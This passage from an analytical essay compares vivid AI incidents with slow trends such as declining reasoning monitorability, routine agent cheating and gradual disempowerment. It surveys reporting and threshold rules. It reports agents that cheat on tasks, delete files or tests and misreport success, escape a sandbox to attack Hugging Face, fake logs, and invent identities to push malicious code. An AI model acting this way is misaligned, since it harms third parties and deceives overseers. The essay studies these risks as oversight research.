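The average here is a geometric mean. A model that gives the right continuation a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. At 12.5%, its perplexity falls to 8. Some design changes also improved silent reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though the researchers call their measures imperfect.

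Lower perplexity is the main goal of the first stage of training, so the decline in written reasoning may be a side effect of ordinary progress. If so, it would be hard to stop, and critics would have no reckless decision to attack. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write less of its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls for every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their ability to reason silently.

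The trend did get press attention, because Astra's release gave reporters a new product to write about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety nonprofit, told Mills that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) said the issue was more urgent after the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) also opened its case for keeping AI understandable with that summer's incidents.

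In these examples, a vivid incident helped people explain a dull trend instead of drawing attention away from it. There are only a few such articles, but they are a reason to doubt that incidents and trends always compete for attention.

### Routine cheating

Developers have known about reward hacking for years, and independent testers now measure it regularly. In July 2026 AISI reported the results of testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

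The widest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated. These are some of the results:

| | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
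| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest cheating rate among agents is almost 80 times the lowest. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

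Most individual cases of AI cheating are minor and undramatic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, covering cheating and other misbehavior. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as causing no real damage and only 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints. People probably post about unusual cases more often than ordinary ones, so the true share of severe cases may be lower.

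A steady rate also gives nobody a particular reason to act today rather than next month. If agents cheated in 2% of tasks both last month and this month, a manager can put off the discussion without ignoring anything new. A break-in forces someone to respond, if only to repair the damage.

Rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what they are a share of. NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a hacking test called Cybench. On a set of similar tasks, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The second figure looks about 120 times as high, but it counts only successful runs. Models passed 41.5% of the time, so the share of all runs that passed by cheating was:

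0.371 × 0.415 ≈ 0.15

This 15% is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Different models, tools and detection methods could account for much of the gap. A journalist can describe a break-in without having to explain such differences.

Even evaluators who report rates give special attention to individual incidents. In its account of the cheating tests, AISI put one "stand-out case" under its own heading. A mistake in the setup had made a task impossible, and a model tried to reach AISI's testing systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The separate heading was sensible because this attempt was more serious than the rest. But METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of notable cases, leaves out some of the cheating that METR found, so a reader who relied on it would underestimate how common cheating is.

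Cheating on small tasks matters partly because it may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The attack on Hugging Face also began as an attempt to cheat on a test. In hindsight, a high cheating rate was a warning of that kind of incident, though no one could have used it to predict when or where one would happen.

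It is less clear that cheating is getting worse. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. Both companies' agents had attacked outsiders earlier in the year, so at least some developers seem to have reduced the problem. But the number of cheated tasks can grow even when the rate falls. If a developer cuts its rate from 8% to 0.8% while customers give its agents 20 times as many tasks, that number doubles.

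Real use provides a check on these tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them (roughly 170), the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

### The gradual loss of human influence

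In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function.
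3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others. A company can use its wealth to shape laws, for instance, and then use those laws to become richer.
6. If this continues, people could become unable to affect important decisions or even to secure what they need to live.

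The second premise is the most original. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content. If its revenue came from automated companies and its army consisted of machines, it would lose that reason, even if elections continued.

Gradual disempowerment is a slow failure that could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, so it doesn't have to be an alignment failure.

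Paul Christiano described a related danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), arguing that it is easier to train AI to improve something measurable than to achieve what people want. For example, a police department could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems became more powerful, the measurements would keep improving while people lost the ability to steer the world. Christiano also described a second, more sudden failure, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

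The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Investigators of such a collapse might blame the final shock because, unlike the earlier damage, it would have a specific date.

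Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence without a final shock. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology describe a similar gradual process for individual models. A model might withhold information, then mislead people, and later act against their wishes, while behaving normally most of the time.

One objection is that people would notice and correct course. Workers who lost their jobs would complain, and politicians who wanted their votes would respond. Societies did eventually ban asbestos and CFCs, although the harm from both was slow. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough. A country that restricted AI could fall behind its rivals, and a strike has little force when the employer no longer needs workers. Asbestos victims could rely on trade unions and elections throughout the decades it took to get a ban. The objection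 is convincing only if people act while unions and elections still give them power.

Ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, which is a reply to those who say people could live well without working because they would still own companies or receive payments from the state. Some governments that rely on oil money, and so less on taxes, also listen less to their citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and is a stable democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that governments could prepare.

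A third objection is that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people and help them cooperate. This could work if everyone had good advisers and followed their advice. But an adviser that serves one company faithfully may recommend replacing its staff, and if every company receives the same advice, the combined result may be one none of them wanted.

Earlier machines replaced a great deal of human work without making people powerless. Most displaced workers found jobs that machines couldn't do. The comparison with AI fails if AI can eventually do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people, so much of the dispute is about whether and how quickly that will happen.

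There is no agreed measure of human influence, so nobody can show that it is falling. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, but a rise in that share wouldn't prove that people had lost control. The danger would probably score high on unknown risk, but officials who pay it little attention may be responding reasonably to weak evidence.

### Noticing and acting

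Specialists identified and measured the problems of visible reasoning and cheating without waiting for a disaster, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI, a government body, was already studying how oversight could weaken. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews.

Official action is harder to compare. There seems to be no published count of news stories, parliamentary debates or policy documents that compares these trends with AI incidents. The known responses give only a rough picture:

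| | Who noticed | Measured? | Main official response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less useful visible reasoning | Researchers at AI companies, AISI and nonprofits | Yes | AISI's testing and a senator's letter |
| Routine cheating | Developers and independent testers | Yes | Government testers searched for it and changed their methods |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Philosophers and AI safety researchers | No | None clearly aimed at it |
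| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Not applicable | Letters from federal and state officials, talks and planned investigations in Europe |

The senator, Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, wrote to OpenAI on September 10, a week after Astra's release, about the decline in its models' monitorability. He asked what standard of risk the company had used to approve Astra, and said it should withdraw its models from the public if it couldn't show that people could monitor them well enough. He reacted quickly and forcefully to a technical finding, even though it had no victim.

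But Van Hollen also asked about the attack on Hugging Face, and other senators focused on it. The day before, Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) had called the attack a "major cyber breach" by agents that "went rogue". ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) presented lawmakers' questions mainly as a response to the breach.

More officials responded to the incident than to the trends. Emotion may be one reason, but the incident also involved a victim and possible violations of the law, which gave officials clearer grounds to intervene. The difference in binding action is smaller, since the incident had led to little binding action in the United States by December.

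NIST staff reviewed old test logs for cheating by AI models, checked the suspected cases by hand and warned that they could have missed some. They then began adapting their tests to prevent and detect cheating. This was an institutional decision based on the rate of cheating, but it concerns how the government measures AI, not which models companies may release.

OpenAI's handling of Astra illustrates the difference between noticing a problem and acting on it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was an author of the 2025 warning. OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability and published the unfavorable result, as the paper had recommended, but released the model anyway. Three days later, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that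 "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing," a line quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

Competition is a likelier explanation for that release than dullness, because the people in charge understood the problem and had publicly called it serious. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that each developer may hesitate to pay to keep its models monitorable unless its rivals do the same. They conclude from the Astra case that a bad reputation alone may not be enough to make companies preserve monitorability.

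The release may also have been defensible. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh monitorability against other evidence rather than block every model that scored worse than its predecessor. OpenAI considered Astra one of its safest models in other respects and said it would add more monitoring. Outsiders can't tell how much the result affected the decision.

OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

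OpenAI's decision is the clearest sign that undramatic evidence about a model's behavior can change what a company does. But OpenAI made it two months after taking responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing. Its stated reason also concerned what the model did, not whether people could read the model's reasoning.

One suggestion in the 2025 paper is that a developer could go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. This would make it easier to see whether a measurement affects a decision. A company that set a minimum score in advance, before it knew how well the new model would sell, would have to follow its rule or visibly break it, whether or not the score alarmed anyone.

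## Reporting rules and what they leave out

A rule can make people examine a warning that doesn't alarm them. American aviation has had a system for this since 1976, created after a missed warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told their company, which had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

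### What pilots report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was meant to catch warnings that are easy to overlook, but it was created only after a disaster. It opened 16 months after the crash, although hearings in 1958 had already raised the need for national data on incidents.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything unsafe to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), even if it did no harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for people who report their own violation within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes all names and destroys the original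 reports.

Two analysts screen every report within five working days, so a report doesn't have to be striking to get attention. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and can phone whoever wrote the report for details. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says reports in seven categories get immediate attention. In 2023 the system received 106,087 reports, or about 408 per working day.

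When a report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 they had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. They included two about problems that would not have made the news. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed that in bad weather pilots might not see the markings on an area of pavement, although the area met official standards. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use. The other led the FAA to promise to correct a chart that differed from the one controllers used.

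ASRS has no power to fix anything itself. According to NASA (2016), it sent 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received 939 responses (42%).

Voluntary reporting is poor at measuring trends. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. The total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many aircraft. The drop doesn't show that flying became safer. Voluntary reports can reveal a dull hazard that someone has noticed, but measuring whether it is becoming more common requires a regular count that doesn't depend on who decides to report.

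### What counts as an incident in law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Lawmakers narrowed the definition before they passed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a broader version in July 2025:

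| | July 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission | Always counts | Counts if it causes death or injury |
| Developer loses control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Counts if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always counts | Counts if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
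| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Counts | Counts |

The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the narrowing among changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Business groups were prominent among those opponents, so lobbying explains the change better than emotion does.

A smaller edit matters more for slow failures. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version lowered the threshold to 50 people but kept only "single incident". If an AI system contributed to 60 deaths, one at a time over five years, they would not meet this definition because they did not happen in a single incident.

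The law didn't cover the year's most famous AI incident, the attack on Hugging Face, either. On August 10 a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack hadn't killed or injured anyone, so only the category for deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, check that category condition by condition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI. The test measured hacking skill, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding such tests. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens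 the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that a company often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone investigates it, which the report is meant to make possible. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The rights category is broader than anything in California's definition, because a biased system could break those laws without any dramatic event. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

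The table below applies these rules to the attack on Hugging Face and to the decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Apart from California's official answer about the attack, the entries are interpretations:

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Decline in Astra's monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| SB 53, final version | Not reportable, according to the state | Not reportable |
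| EU AI Act | Reportable if the harm to property was serious | Not reportable |
| EU code of practice | Probably reportable as a cybersecurity breach | Not reportable as an incident |

Another reason the European answers about the attack are uncertain is that the Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market.

A threshold based on acute harm excludes everything that hasn't yet hurt someone badly, including events that frighten people, so it doesn't quite filter for vividness. The public learned about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face had noticed a break-in and OpenAI chose to explain it. A slow trend has no victim to report it, so public knowledge of it depends more on formal rules.

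SB 53 does contain one provision suited to reporting slow trends. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These summaries are due every three months by default, even if nothing has gone wrong, so they could include a decline in monitorability.

The provision is weak, though, because developers can choose another reasonable schedule and largely decide what to assess. The final law also keeps the summaries confidential, whereas the July version would have made the assessments public. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if a law requires them to report only the risks they have assessed and sets no minimum standard for assessments. They also criticize state laws that stop an agency from sharing what it learns with officials who could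 use it.

AI workers also get less protection than pilots. A pilot can safely report a problem as minor as a badly painted X. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for critical safety risks, and only when they report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed only a slightly worrying average would have trouble meeting that standard.

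Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether information is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. That standard would cover the attack, and the periodic reports they suggest would help with slow trends. OpenAI now also wants a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Incident collections built from news

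Researchers and officials can use public collections of incidents to see how often AI goes wrong. Two of the main collections rely on news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses AI to summarize and label articles. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event, such as the *Guardian*, Reuters and *Wired* stories on the Hugging Face attack.

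The OECD's method can produce errors as well as gaps. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the attack accurately. Another OECD entry, *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response*, seems to describe the same attack but says the system escaped from a "regulatory sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement for testing products under supervision, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated computer environment. A count of entries would probably include this attack twice.

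Selection by the press is a larger problem. Suppose 20 vivid and 180 dull incidents happen in a year, and reporters cover half of the vivid ones and 5% of the dull ones. The collection then contains 10 vivid incidents and 9 dull ones:

10 ÷ (10 + 9) ≈ 53%

In a hypothetical example, vivid incidents make up 10% of what happened but 53% of the record. The true figures for AI are unknown. The closest evidence comes from research on causes of death, which found that newspapers strongly favored homicide and terrorism over disease. An official who used a record compiled from news reports to correct for the influence of headlines would be relying on the same skewed coverage.

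In May 2026 METR published 44 incidents that it had documented using internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that agents in these incidents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or covering their tracks.

### Logs and investigations

A week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such behavior. AI companies would log all serious misbehavior by their agents, and independent researchers would lead or review deep investigations of the worst cases.

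Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, perhaps by running the same model in similar situations, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples of the behavior. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

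A log of failures is better than relying on the news because it can include failures that no outsider noticed. But people still have to choose which cases to investigate, and vividness could influence which ones they judge to be the worst. Also investigating a small random sample of minor cases would reduce this bias. A log also does little to reveal trends such as the decline of visible reasoning, which don't involve an agent misbehaving.

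A log also depends on what the monitoring system catches. In October, METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also warned that AI systems might cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security equipment.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

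A company can also decide beforehand which measurement would make it act. Anthropic's safety policy does this for the speed of AI research. Faster progress is a warning sign because it leaves people less time to find and fix problems, but it has no victim and no obvious date. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

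1. It observes or expects AI abilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential edition of the report. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR saw the confidential edition and calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

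In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

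Four days later, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

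This is good evidence that a rule can draw attention to an undramatic trend. The threshold gave outsiders a specific number to check, and they argued about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. Without it, Anthropic could have called its research "significantly faster" indefinitely. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, considers it a more important update about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face.

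She also explains why the number is easy to underestimate. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power, so to double overall progress, algorithms alone would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure:

(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

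Keeping progress at twice its earlier pace takes more than reaching that pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Cotra very roughly estimates that researchers would need to work 10 times as fast, as if each had ten days to work in every calendar day. "Twice as fast" and "ten days in one" describe the same finding, but the second would probably alarm more people. A fixed threshold is useful because it applies whichever description is used.

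Thresholds have weaknesses too. An acceleration of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one of 2, yet only the second triggers the rule. Anthropic also chose the threshold, collected the data and decided when the data met the threshold. Investors may welcome news of rapid progress, so reporting in a filing that it had met the threshold probably did the company less harm than admitting a security failure would have.

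Companies can also weaken their own rules. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 makes such changes easier to see by requiring large developers to publish their approach to thresholds and justify any material change within 30 days, but it doesn't set how strict the thresholds must be.

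A threshold is most useful when crossing it triggers a specific action. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and the company paused some internal work on the model until security improved. The attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful.

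### The cost of noticing more

Rules that catch more warnings also produce more false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that alarming behavior in published studies has largely turned out to have harmless explanations. The explanation affects the remedy, because a simple filter may stop a model that misunderstood its task, but a model deliberately evading control would find a way around it.

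*Model Incrimination* describes a method for telling these cases apart. Researchers read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change its environment to see whether its behavior changes as each motive would predict. They can't check the true motive directly, so they look for several experiments that support the same explanation. The first step depends on readable reasoning, so the decline of visible reasoning could also make dramatic incidents harder to explain.

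Too many alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop checking warnings properly because most have been harmless. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and cheat in 0.8% of them, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. That makes 8,000 cases a day, about 20 times as many as ASRS receives. Staff could review a random 5% of them, or 400 cases, and still learn whether the types of cheating were changing. But if five of the 8,000 cases were severe, the chance that the sample would include at least one is only:

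1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The company would therefore need a separate alarm for severe cases, and the random sample would protect against relying on that alarm alone.

Measurements can also miss what their designers didn't think to count. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that watched only for full automation would have missed the gradual acceleration that METR measured six months later. ASRS partly avoids this problem by letting people describe any hazard in their own words.

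Risk judgments can go out of date. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking test 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. No single improvement had prompted a review. If AISI had given its original decision an expiry date, staff would have had to reconsider it even though nothing had yet gone wrong.
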